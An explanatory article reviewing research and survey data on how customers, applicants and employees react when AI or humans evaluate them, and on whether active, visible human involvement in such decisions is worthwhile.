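# Active and visible human involvement when AI evaluates customers and employees

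## What the recommendation says and which decisions it covers

Many companies use AI to evaluate customers, applicants and employees. A lender might use a model to estimate who will repay a loan, and an employer might use a program to sort CVs before a recruiter reads them. In this kind of AI-driven evaluation, software scores, ranks or makes decisions about a person, whom researchers call the decision subject. Someone at the company is usually still involved, but their involvement can range from reading every file to glancing at a dashboard once a month.

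Marketing professors Gizem Yalcin Williams of the University of Texas at Austin (published as Gizem Yalcin) and Stefano Puntoni of the Wharton School advised companies that use AI for evaluation and feedback to keep "some active human involvement" in the process (*How AI Affects Our Sense of Self*, *Harvard Business Review*, September-October 2023). They also recommended "making that involvement clear to customers or employees". A company can do either without the other. Merely watching over the algorithm does not count as active involvement, because participants in one of their studies reacted positively only when the human took an active part.

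The article also gives advice on saving money. Human staff are expensive, and people in the experiments reacted the same way to a rejection whether it came from a person or from AI. Yalcin Williams and Puntoni conclude that companies may not need the "human touch" for bad news, and should consider using people "as often as possible" for good news. They admit that this contradicts traditional managerial thinking, and some practitioners do think otherwise. In December 2025 the Society for Human Resource Management (SHRM), an American professional association, asked HR staff where AI should not be used. One respondent quoted in SHRM's *The State of AI in HR 2026* listed final evaluations of candidates and "delivering critical feedback", the kind of news that Yalcin Williams and Puntoni would let software deliver.

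### The decisions in question

In the article's examples, Upstart, an online lender, uses AI to decide which applicants to lend to. GEICO's DriveEasy program evaluates how customers drive and uses the result to set their car-insurance premiums. Monster and Unilever use AI to assess job candidates, and IBM and Lattice help businesses adopt AI-based performance feedback, which affects promotions and layoffs.

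Closing an account belongs on the same list, although Yalcin Williams and Puntoni give no example of it. A bank might close a customer's account because a fraud model flagged her transfers. She hadn't applied for anything, and customers whose accounts stay open never hear that a model checked them, so the only news customers get from this kind of decision is bad. Taken literally, the advice to save human effort when the news is bad would leave account closures entirely to software.

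The advice fits premiums and performance ratings only loosely, for a different reason. The ten studies behind it dealt with applications that a company either accepted or rejected. A 4% rise in a driver's premium or an employee's rating of three out of five falls somewhere in between, and whether it counts as good news depends on what the person expected.

### How common the practice is

SHRM's surveys of HR professionals give the best-known figures on AI use in hiring and personnel work in the United States. *2024 Talent Trends* (2024) reported that 26% of organisations used AI to support HR activities in January 2024, and *AI in HR* (2025) put the share at 43% a year later. SHRM's December 2025 survey found 39%, with another 7% planning to start during 2026. The four-point drop is weak evidence that use fell, because SHRM did not weight its samples and the latest report gives its sample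 size as 1,908 in one place and 1,722 in another. Use is much more common among large employers, with 60% of organisations with at least 5,000 employees using AI in HR, compared with 33% of those with fewer than 100.

"Using AI in HR" also covers many tasks that don't involve judging anyone. In recruiting, the most common use is writing job descriptions. SHRM reported in 2025 that 51% of organisations used AI in recruiting and 44% screened CVs with it. The 51% must be a share of the organisations that use AI in HR, because only 43% of all organisations did, and the 44% appears to be a share of those using AI in recruiting. Multiplying the three percentages gives about 10% of all organisations screening CVs with AI in 2025, and the same calculation gives about 6% for 2024. By this method, overall use of AI in recruiting rose from roughly 17% of organisations in 2024 to 22% in 2025, and SHRM's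 latest survey puts it at 27%. Recruiting, the part of HR that matters most here, therefore kept growing in AI use while the overall share of organisations using AI in HR dipped.

The figure of one organisation in ten may understate how many applicants encounter such a system, because large employers are more likely to use one and receive more applications. Software that isn't usually called AI also filters many applicants. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2026) cites a 2021 survey by Fuller and colleagues of executives in the United States, the United Kingdom and Germany. Among those whose companies had a recruitment management system, more than 90% used it to filter or rank applicants.

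Estimates of how many firms use AI to rate existing staff depend heavily on what the survey asks. SHRM found that, among organisations using AI in HR in 2024, 25% used it in performance management and only 1% each for promotion and layoff decisions. In a survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers, published by Milanez, Lemmens and Ruggiu in 2025 and summarised by the OECD, about 90% of American firms had software tools to evaluate workers, compared with an average of 35% in France, Germany, Italy and Spain and 11% in Japan. Those tools include anything that sets targets or keeps a leaderboard, with or without AI. Across the six countries, more firms had tools to reward good performance (23%) than to sanction poor performance (14%). If firms also deliver the verdict through these tools, they are doing the reverse of what Yalcin Williams and Puntoni suggest.

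### Five ways to divide the work

A human's contribution depends on the decision arrangement, which is how work is divided between software and people. Suppose a woman asks a bank to lend her $12,000 to replace her car. She has earned well for two years, but before that she was out of work and missed three credit-card payments. The bank's model turns her file into a score.

*AI decides alone.* The model compares her score with a cut-off and the system sends the answer. Nobody at the bank sees her file, and nobody can change the outcome before she receives it. People chose the model and the cut-off, and they may look at the totals each quarter. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) calls this position "over the loop" and warns that people in it notice harm to individuals late.

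*A person monitors.* The system still sends its answers by itself, while an employee watches approval rates, alerts and perhaps a sample of files. She can halt the system or reverse a decision. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) defines a human "on the loop" as someone who can prevent, modify or override a decision that the process produces by default. The employee considers our applicant's missed payments only if something brings the file to her attention.

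*AI screens, human decides.* The model rejects every loan applicant who scores below a cut-off, and no one reads their applications. A loan officer sees the whole file of everyone else and can approve or refuse each loan. The arrangement's name is accurate only for the applicants who pass the screen, since AI alone decides to reject the others. The officer can therefore correct only one of the model's two kinds of mistake. He can refuse a bad borrower whom the model let through, but he never sees the good borrower whom it rejected. Wang and colleagues note that in hiring, automated systems in many cases reject an application before any human reads it.

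This is also roughly where a company ends up if it follows both pieces of advice from *Harvard Business Review*. Before it can reserve its staff for good news, it has to sort the good news from the bad, and the cheap way to do that is with the model.

*AI suggests, human decides.* The officer receives every file, including hers, with the score and a recommendation. He can see that the missed payments coincided with a spell of unemployment, telephone her about it, and approve the loan against the recommendation. Changing the software's output in this way is called an override. *Humanwashing* (2026) identifies one influence on human oversight as whether the machine's suggestion comes before or after the person's own contribution. An officer who writes down his view before seeing the score has at least formed it independently.

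*A person decides alone.* The officer reads the file without any score, can weigh everything in it, and has nothing to override. This is no longer AI-driven evaluation, but experimenters need it as a comparison.

The order above reflects how much authority the human has over the decision, not how many files a human reads. If the model screens out 95 of every 100 applications, the officer reads only five. A monitor who samples one in ten rejections would see more of the rejected applicants than the officer does.

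A company can also offer an appeal, in which a person reviews the application after a rejection, and an opt-out, which lets the applicant choose evaluation by a person from the start. Both depend on the applicant knowing about the option and using it.

### Active and passive, visible and hidden

Human involvement is active when a person makes the decision, or judges the individual case and can change the decision. It is passive when a person monitors the system making the decisions without judging each case. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "human intervention" only when a person has both the competence and the authority to change the algorithm's output. That definition excludes a clerk who reads every file but may not depart from the algorithm's score.

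An organisation chart does not show whether a company's human involvement is active or passive. If the loan officer gets 300 files a day under "AI suggests, human decides", he will probably start approving whatever the model recommends. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* makes the general point that case-by-case approval turns into rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The phrase "human in the loop" does not help much either. In the taxonomy of Baum and Laux, which *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) summarises, a human is in the loop if the process cannot produce an output without their contribution. An officer who must click "confirm" on each loan meets this definition even if he never opens a file, though he is passive in every sense the applicant would care about.

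Involvement is visible when the company truthfully tells the customer or employee what the person involved in the decision did, and hidden when it does not. Involvement can be visible or hidden whether or not it is active, so there are four combinations.

Yalcin Williams and Puntoni recommend human involvement that is both active and visible. For example, a loan officer studies an application, and the bank names him in the approval letter and tells the applicant that he reviewed it. When involvement is active but hidden, the officer does the same work, but the applicant gets an automatic message. The bank pays for his time and may make better loans, but the applicant has no reason to think that anyone looked at her application.

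When involvement is passive and visible, the company truthfully tells customers that staff monitor the system. According to the evidence in the article, customers give the company no credit for this. If the company says "our team reviewed your application" when the team only watched a dashboard, the statement is false and does not make involvement visible in the sense used here. "Humanwashing" seems a fair word for this. When involvement is passive and hidden, staff monitor the system but the applicant is never told, so the process looks the same to her as one in which AI decides alone.

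### Three questions that need separate answers

A company might want a human involved in AI evaluations because customers and employees like it, because it improves the decisions, or because the law requires it. Advice often doesn't keep these reasons separate.

The recommendation in *Harvard Business Review* is meant to help businesses "maximize customer and employee satisfaction". The research behind it measured people's feelings and their opinions of the company, which doesn't show that the human's decisions were any better than the algorithm's. The article's own advice shows that satisfaction can improve when decisions don't. For companies that cannot spare the staff, Yalcin Williams and Puntoni suggest giving the AI a name, an avatar and a conversational manner, because participants who dealt with an AI called Sam responded much as they would have to a human employee. These features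 may well please an applicant, but they don't make the model any better at recognizing that her missed payments have an innocent explanation.

Assessing decision quality requires different evidence: a record of the model's mistakes and of what reviewers did about them. A reviewer can correct a wrong output or replace a right one with a wrong one, and applicants usually can't tell which happened because they see only the result. Companies may not know either. In SHRM's latest survey, 56% of HR professionals said their organisations do not formally measure the success of their AI investments.

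Even when the customer is satisfied and the reviewer is accurate, the legal position depends on who or what made the decision, in the legal sense of the word. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* cites the SCHUFA case, in which the Court of Justice of the European Union held that producing a credit score can itself count as an automated decision. A bank could employ careful loan officers and tell every applicant about them, and a court could still rule that the decision was made when the software produced the score.

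## How customers react when a person or software accepts or rejects them

The research behind the recommendation examined whether human involvement pleases customers. *Thumbs Up or Down* (Yalcin, Lim and colleagues, 2022) compared people's opinions of a company after an algorithm or an employee had accepted or rejected their application. Sarah Lim teaches at the University of Illinois, and the other two authors are Puntoni and Stijn van Osselaer of Cornell University. The paper, published in the *Journal of Marketing Research*, reports ten studies with more than 5,000 participants in total.

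In the basic experiment, a participant applies for something, such as a loan or a membership, and learns that the company has accepted or rejected her. The researchers choose at random whether to tell her that an algorithm or an employee made the decision. She then says what she thinks of the company. In her doctoral dissertation, *Consumers in the Age of AI* (2022), Yalcin asked whether "merely framing" a decision as an algorithm's or a human's would change people's reactions, with everything else held constant. Accepted participants in both groups get the same good news, so if one group likes the company better on average, the reason has to be who they believe made the decision.

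Participants accepted by an employee thought better of the company than those accepted by an algorithm. They also felt more joy, according to Yalcin Williams and Puntoni. After a rejection, who or what made the decision mattered less, but the researchers' accounts differ on how much less. Yalcin Williams and Puntoni write that the effect "disappears" when the news is bad. In their abstract, Yalcin and colleagues say only that the difference is "mitigated", so a small difference may remain.

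The weaker claim is safer to rely on, and a small difference could matter to a company that rejects most applicants. As an invented example, suppose that using an algorithm lowers goodwill toward a bank by one point for each applicant it accepts and a quarter of a point for each applicant it rejects. If the bank accepts 20 of 100 applicants, it loses 20 points among them and another 20 among the 80 it rejects.

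### Why acceptance by a person feels better

Yalcin and colleagues explain the asymmetry with attribution theory, which concerns how people explain events. In a Wharton Business Daily interview written up by Knowledge at Wharton, Puntoni called decisions about applications "diagnostic of some characteristic of ourselves". People like to think well of themselves, so they tend to take credit for good news (internalising) and blame someone else for bad news (externalising).

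Suppose the bank approves our applicant's car loan. She can more easily believe that the decision reflects something good about her if a loan officer made it than if an algorithm did. Yalcin told Rotterdam School of Management (2022) that acceptance by an algorithm would "reduce you to a number just like everyone else". The applicant gets the same $12,000 either way, but she feels less proud and thinks a little less warmly of the bank if an algorithm approved her.

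If a bank turns a customer down, she wants to protect her self-esteem and can do so by blaming whoever or whatever decided. She might tell herself that the officer was prejudiced or in a hurry, or that the algorithm couldn't know why she missed three payments. Puntoni says that people blame something other than themselves in both cases, though in different ways. Her opinion of the bank therefore suffers about equally whether a person or an algorithm rejects her.

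Puntoni also noted the irony that participants didn't seem to treat acceptance by an algorithm as better evidence of merit than acceptance by a loan officer. People expect algorithms to be more objective than humans, and a loan officer may simply have liked the applicant. Participants also dismissed rejections by an algorithm, though by the same logic these should be harder to dismiss.

Customers may also trust algorithms less than humans. Demirdag (2022), in *Consumer Responses to Algorithmic Decisions*, notes that people are often less willing to rely on algorithms for tasks such as forecasting, even though algorithms may predict more accurately. But distrust alone doesn't explain the asymmetry, since a customer who distrusts algorithms should mind being rejected by one at least as much as being accepted by one.

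### What managers expected

In MIT Sloan Management Review's *How Do Customers React When Their Requests Are Evaluated by Algorithms?*, the researchers also describe interviewing and surveying managers from different industries. Most expected customers to react worse to a rejection from an algorithm than from a person, but similarly to an acceptance from either. The customer experiments showed the opposite pattern. Puntoni says companies often tell him they are reluctant to let algorithms decide because they worry about what happens when things go wrong.

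The managers were wrong about how the average participant reacts to a rejection. Their worry may still be reasonable, because they may be thinking of a customer who believes the algorithm made a mistake, can't reach anyone who could correct it, and complains publicly. A rating of the company after a rejection doesn't capture that situation.

### Oversight, silence and an algorithm called Sam

Three of the results bear directly on how a company should design its process and describe it to customers.

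In the study on passive oversight, the researchers compared an algorithm deciding alone, an algorithm monitored by a human, and a human in charge of the evaluation. Only the human in charge improved participants' reactions. According to Rotterdam School of Management, human oversight alone doesn't help because the algorithm still makes the decision.

In another study, some participants weren't told who had made the decision, and they assumed it was a human. A bank that approves loans by algorithm could therefore get the same goodwill as if a loan officer had approved them, as long as it doesn't mention the algorithm. A duty to disclose the algorithm would take that goodwill away. The result also suggests that a bank with a real loan officer gains little by telling customers so, at least those who would have assumed it anyway. It is unclear how many customers would still assume a human decided,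 because the paper came out in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT. Someone whose loan is approved within seconds in 2026 probably suspects that software was involved.

The study with Sam, the humanised AI, used applications to a country club that accepted everyone. Participants dealt with a plain algorithm, a person named Sam, or an algorithm with the same name and a cartoon picture of a man or woman. They felt worst about the club when they dealt with the plain algorithm, and similarly positive about it whether Sam was a person or an algorithm. The humanised algorithm also had a more conversational manner, so the comparison doesn't separate the effects of the name, the picture and the manner.

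Humanising an algorithm may also backfire if the algorithm makes a serious mistake. The American Marketing Association's *When Algorithms Go Bad* (2021) covers research in which consumers responded more harshly to a brand after its algorithm failed if the algorithm had human features.

### How far the results support the advice

The experiments give good reason to think customers like a company better when they believe a human accepted them, but the recommendation of active involvement is broader than that finding. In the study on oversight, the active human was in charge of the evaluation. The researchers did not test a human who decides after seeing an algorithm's recommendation, the arrangement many companies would choose. If our loan officer approves the car loan with the model's score in front of him, the applicant might attribute the approval to his judgement, or she might suspect that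 he just agreed with the computer. Researchers would need to test such intermediate arrangements to learn which reaction is more common.

The researchers had to keep the outcome the same to isolate the effect of who made the decision, so the human in the experiments also could not be more accurate or fairer than the algorithm. A real bank that replaced its model with loan officers would almost certainly lend to some different people, and the officers' choices might be better or worse.

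The result with Sam poses the biggest problem for the recommendation. If a name, a cartoon and a friendly manner can produce the same reaction as an employee, customers are responding to signs of a person, whether or not anyone has exercised judgement on their application. A company that cared only about satisfaction, and had no qualms about the honesty of the cartoon, would choose the cartoon because it is much cheaper. Better decisions or legal requirements would then have to justify paying a real loan officer.

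### Conflicting findings on good and bad news

In *For Me or Against Me?*, Choi and Chao found nearly the opposite pattern. People accepted an unfavourable outcome more readily from an AI, which they presumed to be fair, than from a human. Whether a human or an AI decided mattered less when the outcome was favourable.

The two teams agree that rejecting people by algorithm need not make their reactions worse. They disagree about acceptances, which the commercial argument for involving humans depends on. Part of the disagreement may come from what each team measured, because an applicant can consider a rejection fair and still like the bank less. Ten studies are a lot of evidence for one effect, but one team ran all of them, so a conflicting result from another team deserves some weight.

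Garvey, Kim and Duhachek (2022), in *Bad News?*, found a pattern that partly fits both. Customers resisted a poor offer less when it came from an AI, and responded better to a good offer when it came from a human. But an offer isn't a judgment of the customer, so the attribution account may not apply.

Other chapters of Yalcin's dissertation suggest that reactions to algorithms also depend on the customer and the type of decision. In seven studies on recommendations, consumers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject valued an algorithm's recommendation more than a human expert's. In two experiments on legal decisions, participants trusted algorithmic judges less than human ones, especially when a case was emotionally complex. A loan applicant may likewise find a decision emotional if it depends on a period of unemployment, even if the bank considers it technical.

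### When people can choose who decides

Participants in the ten studies did not choose whether a person or an algorithm judged them. Other researchers have asked people to make that choice before they know the outcome, and their results look much more favorable to algorithms.

Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, looked for a default aversion to algorithms, a reluctance to let a machine decide simply because it is a machine. In their first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income and rated their preference between a human expert and an algorithm from 1 (definitely the expert) to 7 (definitely the algorithm). For each option, the researchers varied the expected return (3% or 21%) and whether the participant kept the final say. Each participant saw the two options side by side in one of the 16 possible combinations.

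The average answer was 3.75, which is not statistically different from the neutral 4. The size of the return mattered far more than who earned it. The average was 4.97 with a promised return of 21% from the algorithm and 2.57 with one of 3%. Keeping the final say changed the average by only 0.5 to 0.7 points.

In the second experiment, 210 participants received a real £1 to invest. The average was 4.09, the return again drove the choice, and having the final say no longer made a detectable difference. The third experiment asked another 210 people to choose between an expert and an algorithm for finding them a date. This time they had a small but statistically significant preference for the human, with an average of 3.5. The final say also mattered more to them than whether the match would be 75% or 95% accurate. (The abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples add up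 to 631. The difference is 210, the size of one more sample.)

These results don't refute those of Yalcin and colleagues, because an investor chooses someone to work for her and can compare the candidates, whereas a loan applicant faces a decider who works for the bank. The dating experiment is somewhat closer to being judged, because a bad match can feel personal, and it was the only one in which participants preferred a human overall. Schaap and colleagues do show that this preference is small compared with a concrete benefit. Yalcin and colleagues kept the outcome equal in their ten studies, so their results don't show whether a bank's customers would rather have a loan officer or a lower interest rate.

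Law professors Derek Bambauer and Michael Risch came closer to that question with a survey of about 4,000 people, described in Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers?* and analyzed in full in *Worse Than Human?* (2022). Each respondent considered one decision about a coffee-shop gift card, a bank loan, a place in a clinical trial or a traffic fine. The researchers randomly assigned a human or an algorithm to make the decision, described the cost, speed and accuracy of both, and asked whether the respondent wanted to switch.

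For the bank loan, 58.4% of respondents chose the algorithm, compared with 44% for the traffic fine. The overall figure was 52.2%, but it partly reflects the combinations that the researchers offered. When the algorithm was cheaper, 61% chose it, and when the prices were equal, 43% did. Respondents also tended to stay with whichever decider they started with, so customers who seem content with a bank's existing system may not actually prefer it. When the survey gave no information about accuracy, 65% wanted the human. Real loan applicants usually lack this information too, since banks rarely publish the error rates of their models or staff.

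In *Heterogeneous preferences and asymmetric insights for AI use among welfare claimants*, 987 Americans compared a public servant, who would take eight weeks to decide a welfare claim, with an AI program that was one to six weeks faster but made 5% to 30% more false rejections. Among the 506 who answered from their own perspective, both the time saved and the loss of accuracy affected willingness to let the AI decide. Experiments that give everyone the same outcome don't capture the harm of false rejections.

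A customer can prefer an algorithm before the decision and still enjoy its approval less than a person's. Our applicant might choose the algorithm because it is quick and cheap, get her loan, and feel less proud than if a person had approved it.

### Opinions and behaviour

Most of this evidence consists of ratings and stated preferences, but a company also needs to know whether these affect what customers do. Dietvorst and Bartels (2021) cite a 2019 study by Luo and colleagues in which people were less likely to buy from chatbots than from human workers. Using software to deal with customers can therefore reduce sales, although buying from a chatbot is quite different from having an algorithm judge your application.

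In studies of advice, people's preferences for a human or an algorithm have been a poor guide to their behaviour. Schaap and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Himmelstein and Budescu, who found that a preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice didn't predict whether or how people used it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports a similar result from an experiment with 572 participants. Those making the decision entered a lottery for £97 and chose how to split the prize between themselves and the Against Malaria Foundation. Some discussed the choice with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another person, and some with nobody. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither the AI nor the human adviser changed how participants split the money.

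Similarly, accepted loan applicants might like a bank better when a loan officer approves them, but still borrow the same amount and shop around just as much for their next loan. A bank could test this by having an officer and a model judge each application independently. Whenever both approve, the bank could choose at random whose decision counts, truthfully tell the customer who decided, and compare how many customers in each group take the loan and later return for another.

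## How applicants and employees react to being judged by software

A customer who dislikes how a bank judged her can try another one, but an employee usually has to return to work the next morning at the company that judged her, and her pay may depend on the next rating. She also knows things about her work that aren't in any database. For example, a saleswoman's sales might fall by a fifth in a year because she spent three months training two new colleagues. Her manager would have seen her do it, but software that rates staff on sales would count the drop without the reason for it.

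The main complaint about software that judges applicants and employees is that it reduces people to numbers and misses context. Newman, Fast and Harmon (2020), in *When eliminating bias isn't fair*, break this complaint into two steps. People first assume that an algorithm turns qualities such as leadership into numbers or leaves them out. They then conclude that it can't put the facts about a person in context because some are missing.

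The complaint concerns procedural justice, the perceived fairness of how a company reached a decision rather than the result. People tend to consider a procedure fair if it is consistent, free of personal bias and based on accurate information. Employees may reject software even where it could plausibly be more consistent and less personally biased than a manager. When Google's personnel analysts proposed using algorithms for hiring and promotion, the company's engineers rejected the idea, even though management could show that the algorithms were more efficient and just as accurate.

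### The same decision from a manager and from an algorithm

In the first of five studies by Newman and colleagues, 199 people recruited online read that either division managers or an algorithm had chosen which half of a company's workforce to promote or lay off. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated the fairness of the managers' decision 4.92 on average and the algorithm's 4.21.

Participants thought that the managers and the algorithm paid about equal attention to hours worked, client billing and profitability. They thought the algorithm paid much less attention than the managers did to leadership, attitude and potential (4.53 compared with 5.43). Yet they guessed that the algorithm considered more factors overall (about 7.5 compared with 6), so they believed it had plenty of information but of the wrong kind.

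The algorithm seemed less fair to participants for both promotions and layoffs, with no detectable difference between the two gaps. Yalcin and colleagues' customers, by contrast, minded an algorithm mainly when it accepted them. The two results are hard to compare because participants here read about strangers' careers, so their own self-esteem was not at stake. With only about 50 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a moderate difference between promotions and layoffs.

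Another study described a performance review in which employees could supply the context themselves. A manager or an algorithm evaluated sales, customer surveys, overtime and a video in which the employee explained the year's challenges and achievements. Our saleswoman could have used the video to describe the months she spent on training. The 197 students who read about this procedure still considered the algorithm less fair than the manager (3.87 compared with 4.35) and more likely to reduce them to a number. They apparently doubted that an algorithm could make proper use of the explanation.

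In a third study, 213 students prepared for a video interview that they believed could put them on a shortlist for real jobs. The researchers told everyone whether an algorithm or a person would score the interview, and told half of them what the scoring would cover. These details made the human evaluator seem fairer but didn't change how fair the algorithm seemed. Students who didn't get the details rated the two about equally fair, so people don't always consider algorithms less fair. But explaining an algorithm's criteria may not make applicants see it as fairer.

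The largest study took place in a real organisation and found the smallest effect. Newman and colleagues described a new procedure for promotions, layoffs and pay to 1,654 employees of a private university. Employees who read that an algorithm would apply it rated its fairness at 3.35, compared with 3.52 among those who read about an HR team. They also felt slightly less committed to the university, at 3.63 compared with 3.80. The criteria affected fairness ratings more than who applied them, with an average of 3.58 when the procedure emphasised leadership, attitudes and potential, and 3.30 when it emphasised profitability, hours and completed projects.

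Employees therefore have much the same complaint about an HR team that only counts hours as they do about an algorithm. A company might gain at least as much by changing what it measures as by putting a person in charge of the measuring. However, the university never introduced the procedure, and only about one in six of the employees contacted responded, so employees could react more or less strongly to a real change.

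Mok, Nanda and Anderson (2023), in *People Perceive Algorithmic Assessments as Less Fair and Trustworthy*, also found that people trust algorithmic risk assessments less than identical human ones and consider them less fair. Findings on recruitment tools are more mixed. *Robots are judging me*, a 2022 review, concludes that applicants generally react well to algorithmic assessments, particularly game-based ones, but that overall fairness ratings vary by tool. Applicants consistently feel that they have less chance to perform and to win over whoever is judging them.

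### When a person can adjust the result

The experiments on customers did not include a person who decides with an algorithm's advice. Newman and colleagues did test this, using a company's year-end bonuses. Their 189 participants read one of four descriptions:

- An algorithm set the bonuses.
- An algorithm set the bonuses, and the HR team could move each one up or down by up to 10%.
- The HR team set the bonuses and could consult an algorithm's recommendations.
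- The HR team set the bonuses without an algorithm.

Participants considered the two procedures led by people fairer than the two led by an algorithm. They considered the algorithm with a 10% adjustment about as fair as the algorithm alone, and the HR team that could consult an algorithm about as fair as the HR team alone. An employer could therefore use software without seeming unfair, as long as people visibly make the decision.

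The 10% limit is quite tight, though. A manager who could double the saleswoman's bonus after hearing about the training might get a very different reaction. Each group also had fewer than 50 people, too few to show that people consider any two of the procedures equally fair.

### Respect, autonomy and resistance

*Relative devaluation in AI transitions* cites evidence that algorithmic evaluation can feel disrespectful when it fails to account for what an individual contributes. It argues that dashboards and rankings draw a company's attention to whatever it can count, so professionals may conclude that mentoring and helping colleagues no longer matter much. For that reason, our saleswoman might reasonably decline to train anyone next year.

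*Perceived algorithmic evaluation and job satisfaction among older employees* found that algorithmic evaluation was related to job satisfaction mainly through employees' sense that the organisation dehumanised them, and much less through their workload. The paper recommends routine human oversight of promotions and performance ratings. But its data show only associations, and the researchers acknowledge that they did not test whether oversight or any other remedy would help.

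Surveillance often supplies the data for a rating, and Rachel Schlund and Emily Zitek (2024) tested its effects in four experiments, with 107, 157, 117 and 814 participants. In SHRM's *AI surveillance in the workplace linked to employee resistance*, Zitek says that algorithmic surveillance made participants feel less autonomous and resist more, for example by complaining, performing worse or intending to quit. HR Dive adds that people monitored by algorithm during a brainstorming session came up with fewer ideas. An employer should take that result more seriously than a low fairness rating, because it shows an effect on the work itself.

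The purpose of the surveillance made a large difference. When participants learned that an AI tool would monitor their work to give them developmental feedback, they reported no loss of autonomy and no greater intention to quit. *Developmental or evaluative?* makes a similar distinction for gig workers, who are more likely to see an algorithm's evaluation as control when it can cost them tasks or income. A developmental purpose is only a partial solution for an employer that wants to rate staff, because the employer can't honestly describe a system as purely developmental if the scores later affect pay.

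Missing context may also influence whether people comply with surveillance. Van Zoonen, von Bonsdorff and van der Heijden (2025) argue in *Algorithmic surveillance and workers' compliance* that researchers have focused on workers' loss of control and overlooked this mechanism. They surveyed 435 online crowdworkers in Europe in three waves.

### When people would rather not have a human watching

Raveendhran and Fast (2021), in *Humans judge, algorithms nudge*, found something that seems to contradict Schlund and Zitek. In five experiments with 3,499 participants in total, people accepted tracking more readily when only technology was involved than when a person was. (Nathanael Fast is also one of the authors of the study on reduction to numbers.)

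In the first experiment, 117 students chose between two versions of an app that would track them while they took a test. An algorithm analysed the data in one version, and a company analyst did in the other. The researchers told students that both versions raised performance by the same amount, and 79% chose the algorithm. In the second experiment, 215 MBA students considered two similar jobs at companies that used a badge to track employees' social interactions. They were more willing to take the job where an algorithm handled the data (3.54 out of 7) than the one where an analyst did (2.66).

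Raveendhran and Fast attribute the preference to fear of judgment. The MBA students expected to worry less about what others thought of them if an algorithm handled the data (3.95 compared with 4.70), and therefore to feel somewhat freer. In another experiment, 1,063 adults rated how motivated they would feel in a job that tracked them. Average motivation was 4.91 with an algorithm, 4.73 with an analyst at an outside company and 4.64 with an analyst in their own company's HR division. Tracking by someone at the same company seems the least welcome, perhaps because that person is in a position to evaluate the employee.

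People can prefer being tracked by an algorithm to being tracked by a person without liking either. Both of the MBA students' averages were below the midpoint of the scale. In the motivation experiment, 82% of participants liked their situation when the company did not monitor them, compared with 47% when an algorithm tracked them and about 41% when a person did. Scientific American describes a meta-analysis by Ravid in which monitoring of any type tended to increase stress and was unrelated to employees' performance. Removing the human may make tracking less unpleasant, but much of the stress probably remains.

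The purpose of tracking can't fully explain the conflict with Schlund and Zitek. Raveendhran and Fast varied the purpose in an experiment with 1,101 employed adults, who again preferred tracking by an algorithm for either purpose. Their acceptance of the algorithm was 3.28 if the company used the data only for feedback and 2.91 if it used them for personnel decisions. For a human analyst, the figures were 2.81 and 2.59.

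A more promising explanation is that people's reactions depend on what the human contributes. The analyst in these experiments examined the same data as the algorithm and had no apparent way of learning why an employee had behaved as she did, so the analyst's involvement gave employees no better chance of being understood. Newman and colleagues' participants, however, expected managers to notice leadership and potential. This would explain why people want a human to evaluate them but not to watch them, although it doesn't explain why Schlund and Zitek's participants reacted badly to algorithmic surveillance. Differences in method may be part of the reason, since some of Schlund and Zitek's participants were monitored while they worked, whereas Raveendhran and Fast mostly asked people to imagine being monitored.

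If this explanation is right, passive oversight could be worse than useless for employees. Customers gave a company no credit for having someone monitor its algorithm, but employees may dislike an HR analyst who looks through their data and never considers their individual case.

Employees may also object to a human evaluator if they have reason to think he is biased. The managers in Newman and colleagues' studies were anonymous, so participants could imagine competent and fair ones. Someone who has watched her manager promote his friends has a good reason to prefer software. *When algorithmic managers fail to fulfill their promises* notes that negative reactions to algorithmic management are not universal, and that people often appreciate algorithms for their precision. College students in *Grading by AI makes me feel fairer?* rated AI graders as fairer than teachers. Grading is very different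 from deciding promotions, but students, like employees, often know the person who judges them and may suspect favouritism.

### How applicants change their answers for an AI

The evidence so far mostly concerns how people feel about being judged by software. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) shows that it also changes how they present themselves. When people believe an AI is assessing them, they emphasise their analytical side and play down intuition and emotion. The paper calls this the AI assessment effect and tests it in twelve studies with 13,342 participants.

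In one experiment, 513 people imagined applying to a fictitious college that would assess how they approached a task. Half were told that an AI would assess them, and half that a person would. The AI group described their approach as more analytical (6.00 compared with 5.59 on a 7-point scale) and less intuitive (4.20 compared with 4.82). Each difference is just over 0.4 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider small to medium. Participants also believed much more strongly that the AI would favour analytical qualities than that a person would (5.79 compared with 4.19), and this belief statistically accounted for part of the difference in their answers.

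The effect was somewhat smaller, at 0.30 standard deviations, among 1,166 people chosen to represent the American population by age, gender and ethnicity. It was stronger among younger people and no longer detectable above about age 62. Knowing more about AI made no detectable difference.

Goergen and colleagues also collected data from real applicants by advertising two event planner jobs on Upwork, a platform for freelancers. The jobs were identical except that an AI would assess applicants for one and a person would assess them for the other. The 278 applicants rated themselves from 1 (strongly intuitive) to 7 (strongly analytical), and their ratings averaged 4.41 under AI assessment and 4.02 under human assessment. This is only modest support because the result barely reached statistical significance, the researchers couldn't guarantee random assignment, and the application form explicitly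 asked people to convince the AI or the recruiter.

The other field data come from Equalture, a company that uses games to assess job candidates. It did not tell applicants who or what assessed them, but the 1,421 surveyed mostly suspected an algorithm. Customers in the study by Yalcin and colleagues had assumed a human when nobody told them otherwise, but a game on a screen presumably looks more automated than a loan application. Applicants who suspected an algorithm more strongly also reported adapting their behaviour more, although the correlation was weak (0.12). Applicants may therefore still adapt their behaviour when an employer doesn't mention its software, and notices that tell them about AI may strengthen this effect.

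### Why this affects who gets the job

An assessment is valid if it measures what the employer wants to know. Some applicants exaggerate their analytical side more than others, as the difference by age suggests, so part of each score reflects how the applicant thinks AI works. If everyone exaggerated by the same amount, the employer could still rank them correctly. As it is, an intuitive event planner who tries to please the software could lose the job to another who answers candidly, even if the employer was looking for intuition.

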